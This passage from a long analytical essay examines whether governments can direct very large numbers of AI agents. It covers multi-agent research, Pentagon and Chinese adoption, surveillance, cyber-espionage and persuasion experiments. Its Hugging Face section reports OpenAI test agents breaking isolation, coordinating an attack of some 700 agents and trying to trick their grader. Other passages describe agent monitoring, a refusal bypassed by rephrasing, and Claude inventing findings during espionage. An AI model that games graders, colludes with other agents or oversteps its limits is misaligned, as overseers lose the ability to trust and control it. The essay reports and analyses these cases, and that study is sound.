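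Some of the trouble comes from poor design. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews research by Cemri and colleagues, who tested seven popular systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. Gains over a single agent were often minimal. The causes included vague roles, information that never reached the agent that needed it, and agents that stopped too early. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts the failure rate of such systems in real use at 41 to 87 percent and attributes most of the failures to coordination. It also notes that many comparisons give some arrangements more information than others, so a team's better results may come from the extra information rather than from how it was organised.

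### Half a million lines and 30,000 agents

Engineers have since run larger teams of agents with far better results. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language into another. The original had 535,496 lines of code. One engineer directed the whole port, which took 11 days and about 50 workflows, or planned sequences of agent work.

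For the main translation, Sumner used four groups of 16 agents and gave each group its own copy of the files, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The 64 agents finished in about two days, at roughly 8,400 lines each. Each change went through two separate reviews for faults before it was added. Even so, none of the code worked at first. The compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, reported about 1,600 errors, and Claude needed about 12 hours to fix them.

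Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story, but there is some outside support for it. The programmer Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained a version of Bun newer than any on Bun's public release page. This fits Sumner's claim that Claude Code now uses the translated program and that hardly anyone noticed the switch.

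Anthropic runs many more agents than that. About 30,000 at a time did research and engineering on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The company says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show that the 30,000 agents followed one plan. The agents were probably working on many separate projects, which would make the platform more like the tax office than the military campaign.

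A government may be more interested in how the agents are monitored than in how many there are. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that it examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. According to Mint, another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. A small staff can evidently supervise 30,000 agents if it trusts its monitors, but these figures don't show how many bad actions the monitors missed.

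### Why software is the easy case

The translation of Bun had an almost complete definition of success from the start, because the new program was supposed to do whatever the old one did. Where the two give different results, something is probably wrong. A computer can run thousands of these comparisons in minutes, and if a change makes things worse, the engineer restores the old file. Without such checks, the 64 agents would have produced half a million lines that nobody could safely use. Even with them, people still have to make some judgements. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

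A government could use the same method to replace its old tax software, because it could check that the new program calculates the same bills from last year's returns. But it couldn't use the method to decide what the tax rate should be. The effects of a new rate take years to appear, and a recession or a war may hide them, since there is no way to see how the same country would have done under the old rate. People also disagree about how much growth they would give up for a fairer distribution.

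Without a good test of its agents' work, a government has to set them a target it can measure, such as cases closed or complaints received. A hundred thousand agents may then find ways to improve the number without improving anything else, as Chinese officials did with their harvest reports. Plenty of public work can be tested only in part. Decisions on disability benefits, for example, have written rules and an appeal process, so errors come to light, but slowly and only if the claimant complains.

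### The attack that nobody ordered

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no permission to work together. OpenAI was testing their skill at exploiting software flaws and meant to keep each one isolated. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents hoped to learn how the program that graded them worked so they could trick it into passing them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands of agents, which is less precise than METR's count.

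More than 50 agents were taking part within hours of the first message. One of them soon became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for owning a piece of work, vetoing a step or telling others to stop. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks so that the rest of the group could learn from the results. Others recruited volunteers by pressuring agents that had little budget left.

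The main coordinator noted "too many duplicate efforts", and the agents sometimes came into conflict. By 13 July, the group still hadn't found a general way to fool the grader. It had spent much of its time trying to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. METR says it is hard to know how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them, though some of the experiments would have been impossible for a single agent.

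Outsiders rarely see an incident like this in such detail, but the inquiry had limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher had six days at OpenAI. There were more than a thousand very long records, and they had to let AI agents, which were often unreliable, read most of them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models.

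In the controlled experiments, teams ran into trouble well before they reached 100 members. At OpenAI, a group of more than 1,000 agents divided up work, delegated it and learned from the results, although nobody had designed an organisation for them. The models were newer, which may explain part of the difference. The OpenAI result is somewhat encouraging for a state that wants to direct large numbers of agents.

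OpenAI chose the models, set the tasks and paid for the computing, but for several days the agents took assignments from one another. Of 533 agents that were already using the channel before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it had nothing to do with their assigned tasks. According to METR, they did so because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. A government would want agents that cooperate this readily for a large project, but the same readiness could make it easy for some other agent to redirect thousands of them.

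### From ruler to coordinator to agents

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer or a ruler, hands work to an agent, who in economics is usually a person. The agent may have different aims and knows more than the principal about how the work is being done. A ruler who uses AI has this problem with the coordinator he instructs. The coordinator has it again with the agents below it, and the ruler may never deal with those agents directly.

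Agents can fail to serve one purpose even when their aims are ordinary. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass the test, while OpenAI wanted to find out what they could do. On most tasks, an agent would satisfy both aims by doing the work honestly. When the task was impossible, honest work would have shown OpenAI what the agents could do but failed the test, and the agents tried to pass.

A ruler can't control AI agents with pay or promotion, and nobody knows whether threats would influence them reliably, so their owners depend on training and monitoring. Agents are in some ways easier to check than people, because engineers can search the full record of an agent's work or test it in thousands of invented situations before giving it any real authority. But copies of one model share its faults, so there may be none that would refuse to join a scheme or warn someone about it, as a few human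 officials might.

The layers of a hierarchy add to the problem. If each handover preserves the ruler's purpose 99 percent of the time, the purpose survives five handovers about 95 percent of the time (0.99^5), and about 5,000 of 100,000 workers end up doing something else. At 95 percent per handover, the number is nearly 23,000. Failures near the top do more damage. A confused worker spoils one job, but each of the ten coordinators just below the top directs 10,000 workers. A plotter who wanted to give an AI system a hidden loyalty would presumably start with those coordinators.

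*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests learning from the growth of firms, where size can bring savings but also extra costs. In firms, the person in charge need not be the best at the work. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that in their web research tasks, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. A ruler might therefore choose a simpler coordinator that his engineers understand well, and leave the hard work to more capable models. With OpenAI's and Google's models, though, such mixed teams did worse than teams with only strong members. Clever workers might also find it easy to deceive a simple coordinator.

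### A test with 100,000 agents

To show that it can direct 100,000 agents, a government would have to give them one aim that they can't achieve by working separately, and let outsiders measure the result. Planning relief after a simulated earthquake would be a suitable test, because hospitals, food depots and repair crews all need the same roads and trucks. The government should repeat the exercise with 100,000 uncoordinated agents and with a coordinated team of 1,000. If either does as well, the large organisation has added nothing.

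The testers should also try to disrupt it. Halfway through, the government could change the aim, for example from saving the most lives to clearing the capital first, and auditors would measure how long 99 percent of the agents took to switch. Some agents should get impossible tasks, as some did at OpenAI, and others should get orders from someone with no authority to give them. Finally, the government would tell all the agents to stop. The auditors would need their own records, which the agents could not alter, to check that every agent had stopped.

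Copies of one model that can communicate may all go wrong together, so one run in which 100,000 of them obey is weaker evidence that disobedience is rare than it would be if they acted independently. The number of runs therefore matters more than the number of agents. After 20 runs without a collective failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Getting that upper limit below 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a failure.

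## What government offices and armed forces do with AI agents now

No government has publicly shown that it can turn 100,000 agents to one aim, but the US Defense Department says its staff have built more than that many. They did so on GenAI.mil, a website that gives soldiers, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. It is the best-documented case of a government handing agents to its workforce. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.)

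### From 80,000 users to more than a million

The US Defense Department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Posters around the Pentagon and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged everyone to use it, according to the news site of Joint Base San Antonio. About two months later, every military service except the Coast Guard had adopted it in place of older tools, DefenseScoop reported.

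In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer, which *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) presented as a way for staff to build their own agents. Staff describe what they want in ordinary language and need little or no programming. By 23 April they had built 100,000 agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, but a dispute over how the military could use it ended that plan.

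Officials have counted users in several ways:

| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February | 1 million | "Unique users" since the launch |
| May | 1.3 million | Users of GenAI.mil |
| May | 1.5 million | The department's whole "AI user base" |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" |
| 26 June | 1.6 million | People who "have used" GenAI.mil |
| 30 June | 1.7 million | Users of GenAI.mil |
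| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who "have used" GenAI.mil |
| Late September | Over 2 million | Users in a single week |

The February total, from the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, includes anyone who tried the site once, as does the 1.6 million in a later release (Department of War, 2026). *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) quotes the larger figure for May from Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who was speaking about AI use across the whole department.

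Michael also changed the claim from users to daily users. In a June speech covered in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. A page sponsored by Google, Defense One's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, has since claimed "1.7 million daily users". The number of prompts, or requests typed into the system, makes daily use on this scale hard to believe. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) put the total at just over 57 million in late May, more than five months after the launch. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached that total in 38 days.

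James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave more plausible figures in September. He said 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about half a million seemed to use AI nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Those near-daily users are about one in six of the department's three million people.

A day or so later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to a top Pentagon official. That figure is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the site. Mazol's total was probably out of date, since a colleague had already given the same number on 30 June, and the arrival of ChatGPT may have drawn in new users. Officials don't seem to have published a newer total, and in November ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* still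 used the figure from the summer.

Officials also give different dates for the starting point. They agree that about 80,000 people used generative AI before the expansion, but Mazol dated this figure to the start of Trump's second term in January 2025, while Michael said in May that it was from a year earlier and in June that it was from December. Growth to 1.5 million is impressive over any of these periods, but the rate depends on whether it took six months or a year and a half.

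### How much people use it

Prompt counts measure use better than user counts do. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* reports that by 10 March, 1.2 million people had sent 40 million prompts and uploaded more than 4 million documents. That is an average of about 33 prompts per person in three months, or two and a half a week. Only 26,000 people, about one user in 46, had completed training, though future sessions were fully booked.

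Use may even have slowed after that. The first 40 million prompts came at about 440,000 a day, and the next 17 million, up to late May, at about 230,000 a day. The two totals may not count prompts in the same way, and the later one may have been a few weeks old when it appeared. Agents may also do more work per prompt than chatbots do. Still, these figures don't show that use was growing as fast as the number of users.

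The Pentagon's use of GenAI.mil in those months was tiny compared with what a single very large data centre could handle. If each prompt kept a model busy for a minute, 440,000 prompts a day would occupy about 300 copies of the model on average. At ten minutes per prompt, they would occupy about 3,000. Such a data centre could run at least half a million agents on a top model.

### What a custom agent does

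A custom agent on a platform like this is often just a saved set of instructions, perhaps with reference documents, that one employee reuses for a recurring task. Google supplied eight ready-made agents for jobs such as summarising meeting notes, building budgets and checking proposals against the national defence strategy. According to Vincent, staff can now use ChatGPT similarly to fill out travel forms.

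Nobody outside the department can tell how many of these agents are in regular use. A release of 26 June mentioned "hundreds of thousands", but four days later Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said there were more than 100,000 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Another Google-sponsored page, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, claims over half a million. All three figures may count agents that people have created, including any that someone tried once and forgot.

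GenAI.mil doesn't amount to coordinated state use of AI. The leadership chose the tool and pressed employees to use it, but employees chose the tasks, and 100,000 agents drafting memos for 100,000 people don't serve one purpose. One official told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. This pressure makes the user counts less informative, because an employee can satisfy such an order by logging in.

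The shared platform could still make coordination easier later. Before it existed, the services used separate tools. On 26 June, the department began connecting its policy search engine to GenAI.mil so that staff in every service could consult the same rules. If a central office can add a source of information for everyone, it could presumably add a standing instruction too, and whether employees noticed would depend on how openly it did so.

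### What China has ordered and bought

The Chinese State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets cover industry, consumer products and public services together, so China could meet them with very few agents in its ministries.

In October 2025, the internet regulator and the national planning commission issued instructions for government offices on using large models. The instructions list suitable uses, such as answering citizens' questions, drafting documents and supporting decisions in emergencies, and say that models should assist officials. They also say that county governments should generally reuse the models and computing power of higher levels of government instead of building their own. If local governments follow this, thousands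 of offices could end up relying on a few systems run by their superiors. That would make central direction easier than it would be with 100,000 homemade agents, but the instructions don't show what the offices have done.

In February 2025, the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's models to handle 240 kinds of government task. Each has a human guardian who is responsible for its work. Officials claimed that the software corrected the format of documents with more than 95 percent accuracy and cut review time by 90 percent. They announced these results at about the same time as the system, without an independent test.

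The best public evidence of the Chinese armed forces' use of AI comes from procurement records. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Reuters later found DeepSeek's models named in a dozen military tenders from 2025. These records show what units wanted to buy and which suppliers they chose, but not whether the products worked or soldiers used them. China publishes nothing like the Pentagon's user counts, so public records don't show whether the Chinese or the American military uses agents more.

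### The Emirates' promise

The United Arab Emirates plans to run half of its government on agentic AI within two years, according to a headline listed in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, had earlier set a 2025–2027 budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to become what it calls the world's first AI-native government, with more than 200 AI systems.

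Such a plan probably has the best chance in a small, rich state with modern records and few people who can veto a project. But "half of a government" could mean many things. Suppose that licence renewals and other simple requests make up 80 percent of an office's cases but take 20 percent of its staff's time. If agents handled all of them, the office could say it was 80 percent automated while people still did four fifths of the work. The plan will be easier to judge if the government publishes how many cases agents decide without an official, and how many of those decisions people successfully appeal.

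### How much time it saves

Most of the Pentagon's evidence on time saved is anecdotal. Michael said AI could cut the drafting of a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a task force that builds agents with military units, said one agent cut a cyber task for the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These claims may well be true, but the people making them are promoting the tools and chose which examples to share. They also didn't report any comparison of errors in the old and new work.

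Even if the claimed savings on reports are accurate, they are small relative to the size of the department. It sent Congress around 1,400 reports in 2020 (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). If AI saved 195 hours on each, the total would equal the work of about 150 full-time employees, in a workforce of three million. Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, has said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when computers replaced typewriters.

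Civil services have run better tests, though mostly of assistants rather than agents. The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants from October to December 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of a working day. In Pennsylvania, 175 state employees who tried ChatGPT reported saving 95 minutes on the days they used it. Both figures are the users' own estimates, with no comparison group doing the same work without AI.

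Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of the AI assistant Copilot with about 1,000 licences, and observed people doing set tasks with and without it. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Many companies have had the same experience.

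Some work comes closer to full automation. A British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Reading the responses by hand, even at one a minute, would have taken over 800 hours. Sorting comments is an easy case, though, because a few mistakes among thousands hardly change the themes, whereas a mistake in a benefit claim matters a good deal to the person making it.

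These trials tested software from 2024 and 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do.

### What auditors found, and what gets in the way

American auditors know more about how many AI systems agencies have than about what those systems achieve. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported uses of AI at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These figures come from lists that the agencies compile themselves, and an earlier GAO audit found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 lists it examined. The public lists also largely leave out defence and intelligence, where coordinated use would matter most.

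Security approval is one of the slowest steps. Stanley said new software can wait up to two years for approval to run on the Pentagon's networks, by which time a model may be obsolete. The department is testing agents that would do some of the paperwork. GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work so far, and even there ChatGPT arrived more than six months after OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced it.

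Michael explained that the department can't do classified work in an ordinary commercial cloud and has to use specialised systems cut off from other networks. A government that claimed computing time from companies in an emergency would therefore have to relax its secrecy rules or keep the most sensitive work off their machines. Stanley said in September that "we don't have the capacity", and the department is asking for close to $30 billion for the 2027 fiscal year to expand and modernise its computing.

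Old and scattered records may be harder to fix than any of these problems, because leaders can't make them consistent quickly just by ordering it. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and moves military supplies, handles roughly 13 billion transactions, and its staff still have to check several systems that follow different practices, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). An agent that reads two databases with different codes for the same spare part may order it twice or not at all. In Britain, an estimated 28 percent of central government's computer systems were outdated by its own definition in 2024.

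Connecting the records creates a new security risk. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, described an AI system that reads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. Each set of records may be safe for its users to see, but together they could reveal which units will be unfit to fight two months from now. Security officers who understand this will have reason to keep agents apart, even when the leadership wants them to work together.

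Many of these obstacles resemble those large companies face, as Fortune (2026) noted about the Pentagon in June. A ruler who waived security approval and training would have AI agents with broad access running on networks that foreign spies want to enter.

### Evidence of agents working across agencies

Hetrick's task force built one of the few tools that work across agencies. For the 2026 football World Cup, it worked with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military on an agent that writes short incident reports. He said the agent cut the time per report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. This single agent helps several agencies with paperwork, which is still some way from many agents pursuing an aim together.

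Army Cyber Command began using AI agents in April for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and is now planning a complete unit of agents with different roles. People check all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The agents in this unit would presumably share an aim, but they belong to a single command.

Coordination across a government would leave different traces. Suppose a president wanted to cut off a foreign arms dealer. AI agents at the treasury would freeze his accounts, those at customs would hold his cargo, and those at the foreign ministry would cancel his visas. They would all work under one instruction and respond to what the others found. Auditors could look for that instruction in the records of all three agencies, and check whether the agents had permission to change files or only to read them. They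 could also look at what happens when the aim changes. If agents in several ministries switched to the new aim on the same afternoon, before anyone had sent new orders to the staff, their direction would clearly be coming from the top of the government.

Budgets might give an earlier sign. In July, the Pentagon gave Accenture an $821 million order for work on its War Data Platform, including data operations and tool integration. A similar contract that let agents act in the systems of several ministries would be much stronger evidence than another million users. Intelligence agencies could keep such a contract secret, so the lack of public evidence is less informative about them than about tax offices and welfare departments.

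## What AI has added to surveillance, espionage, persuasion and drone warfare

A government that connected its AI agents across ministries would still have to turn their work into power over people. The obvious ways to do that are surveillance, espionage, persuasion and drones, and Amodei expects AI to transform all four. There is now some evidence of what AI has added to each. It is strongest for persuasion, where researchers ran controlled experiments, and weakest for drones, where most of the large numbers come from demonstrations.

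### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful study of AI as a tool of political control, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), is about facial recognition in China. It uses 9,267 reports of political unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

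When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events in a quarter), the agencies' purchases rose in the next quarter by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts. Some other local change might have caused both, so the economists also looked only at unrest that the weather helped to bring about. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. This method gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

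It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police bought most where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually comes with unrest, and found that it had less effect in places that already owned more facial recognition. One standard deviation more AI weakened the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. With all the controls included, the estimate is 28 percent, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 2 to 54 percent. Surveillance cameras alone made no clear difference, but cameras combined with AI cut the effect by half or more. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not have a significant effect, so the result probably isn't just a sign of modern, well-run local government.

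Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks. This is a small step toward a state that no longer needs its people, though departments still need officers to make arrests.

Only about a quarter of the events in the data were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Beraja and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so a tool used there reaches a large share of humanity, but the measured effect on their lives is modest. The tools may also spread to other countries, since companies that won a security contract after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting.

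### Language models in censorship and policing

Police can use facial recognition to identify people in a public square. Language models can also read what people write, which used to require many censors and analysts. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag politically sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. The leak showed that someone was building such a system, but not who used it or how well it worked.

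Chatbots can also do some of the censoring. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent of them and Baidu's 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 percent. Readers can look elsewhere when a search engine hides a page, but they may not realise that a chatbot's short, confident answer is incomplete.

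The most detailed public evidence on policing comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes accounts the company banned. In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion and write daily reports for superiors. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to help with a report on suppressing dissent, but complied after the user rephrased the request, and named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

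In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this did not disable the platform, which runs on other models on local machines.

These cases show how much labour AI can save, but their figures cover reports and phone numbers, not arrests made or protests prevented. There seems to be no study of language models comparable to *AI-tocracy*. Even so, the Malian case suggests that mass surveillance no longer requires a rich state with thousands of engineers. If dozens of governments independently built similar systems, they could affect far more people than any one of them could.

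### How much of the spying AI did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

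Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated that share. In its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to six hours and people for two to 20 minutes, so people supplied about 1 to 14 percent of the working time. But time is a poor measure of who was in charge, because a commander who spends ten minutes choosing a target does more to decide the outcome than an assistant who spends four hours on the details.

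Several security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report included none of the technical traces other defenders would need to check it. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic first announced that the attack had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The company has an interest in its models looking powerful, but few companies would choose to promote a product by announcing that spies had used it.

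Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. This was a serious weakness because the hackers had to check its results.

The later cases are more extensive and somewhat better supported. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic found that people in such operations often supervised the work rather than doing it themselves. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence gathering, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took email from at least eight organisations and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security software detected the group's tools, AI agents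 automatically rebuilt them. This time Anthropic published technical traces, and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured similar abilities under controlled conditions. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No staff were defending the network, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended ministry.

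AI may not give states much of an advantage over everyone else. In another of Anthropic's cases, one politically motivated person attacked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. More break-ins by more people would make the world less secure without making any government dominant. The state-linked campaigns only stole information, as far as Anthropic reports. To affect most of humanity, a state would have to use such break-ins to stop essential services in many countries at once, or to steal something that changed the balance of power.

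### An experiment in persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against some of the best human persuaders they could recruit. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. They weren't told which they had been talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

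The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The "selected" members of the public were the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament. The table shows how far each group moved people beyond the change in the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
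|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points. Of those who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. Forty-three of the human debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

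The debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more material than people could, rather than by finding an irresistible argument. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, which should worry anyone who relies on the public to spot lies.

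In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the human fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

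### From a conversation to a country

Suppose a government tries to change opinion in a country of 50 million adults by having its AI talk to one in ten of them once, for 14 minutes. About 49,000 agents could hold all five million conversations in a day, far fewer than a large data centre can run. If the effect faded as it did in the experiment, the national average would be only 0.19 points higher several months later. That could matter in a very close election, but it wouldn't give the government control over what people believe.

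The main difficulty would be getting people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour. Paying five million people at that rate would cost £14 million, which any sizeable state could afford but could hardly spend in secret. The participants had also volunteered for research, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may be harder to persuade. The persuaders were strangers, and nobody argued the other side, whereas in a real campaign an opponent could also use AI.

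A government might avoid the recruiting problem by controlling a chatbot that people already use. It could influence them many times, on many subjects, without starting a political conversation. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would strengthen the first effect, sustain it or just bore people. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because Amodei's prediction about propaganda depends on an AI using years of information about a person rather than a 14-minute conversation with a stranger.

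Real influence operations have mostly failed to find an audience. Anthropic describes nine and rates most of them on a six-level scale of how far their material spread. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Hardly anyone responded, and Anthropic rated the operation a two. A Kenyan campaign that produced batches of 50 posts got a one. The highest rating, a four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that used AI to write scripts and reached listeners through daily broadcasts on an FM radio station.

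These cases probably make influence operations look weaker than they are. Anthropic stopped several before they had time to grow. It also sees only operations that use its own models, so its report wouldn't include any that succeeded with another company's model or an open-weight one.

One of the nine resembled the experiment more closely. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 messages by an activist, imitate his style and chat with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. An AI posing as a trusted friend might be far more persuasive than a stranger. But Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone changed their mind. People who learn of such tricks may also trust all messages less.

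### How many drones one person can direct

Until recently, each drone usually needed at least one pilot. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones hidden in trucks, and President Zelensky said each had its own operator. If one person could direct hundreds of drones, a state could fight with far fewer soldiers, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order.

The best public account of drones coordinating with one another in combat also comes from Ukraine. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. People choose the target area, and the drones coordinate the timing and order of their strikes. An officer said his unit usually sent three drones and had used as many as eight. A crew of three ran an operation that would once have taken nine people, which still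 meant one person for every drone in a typical attack.

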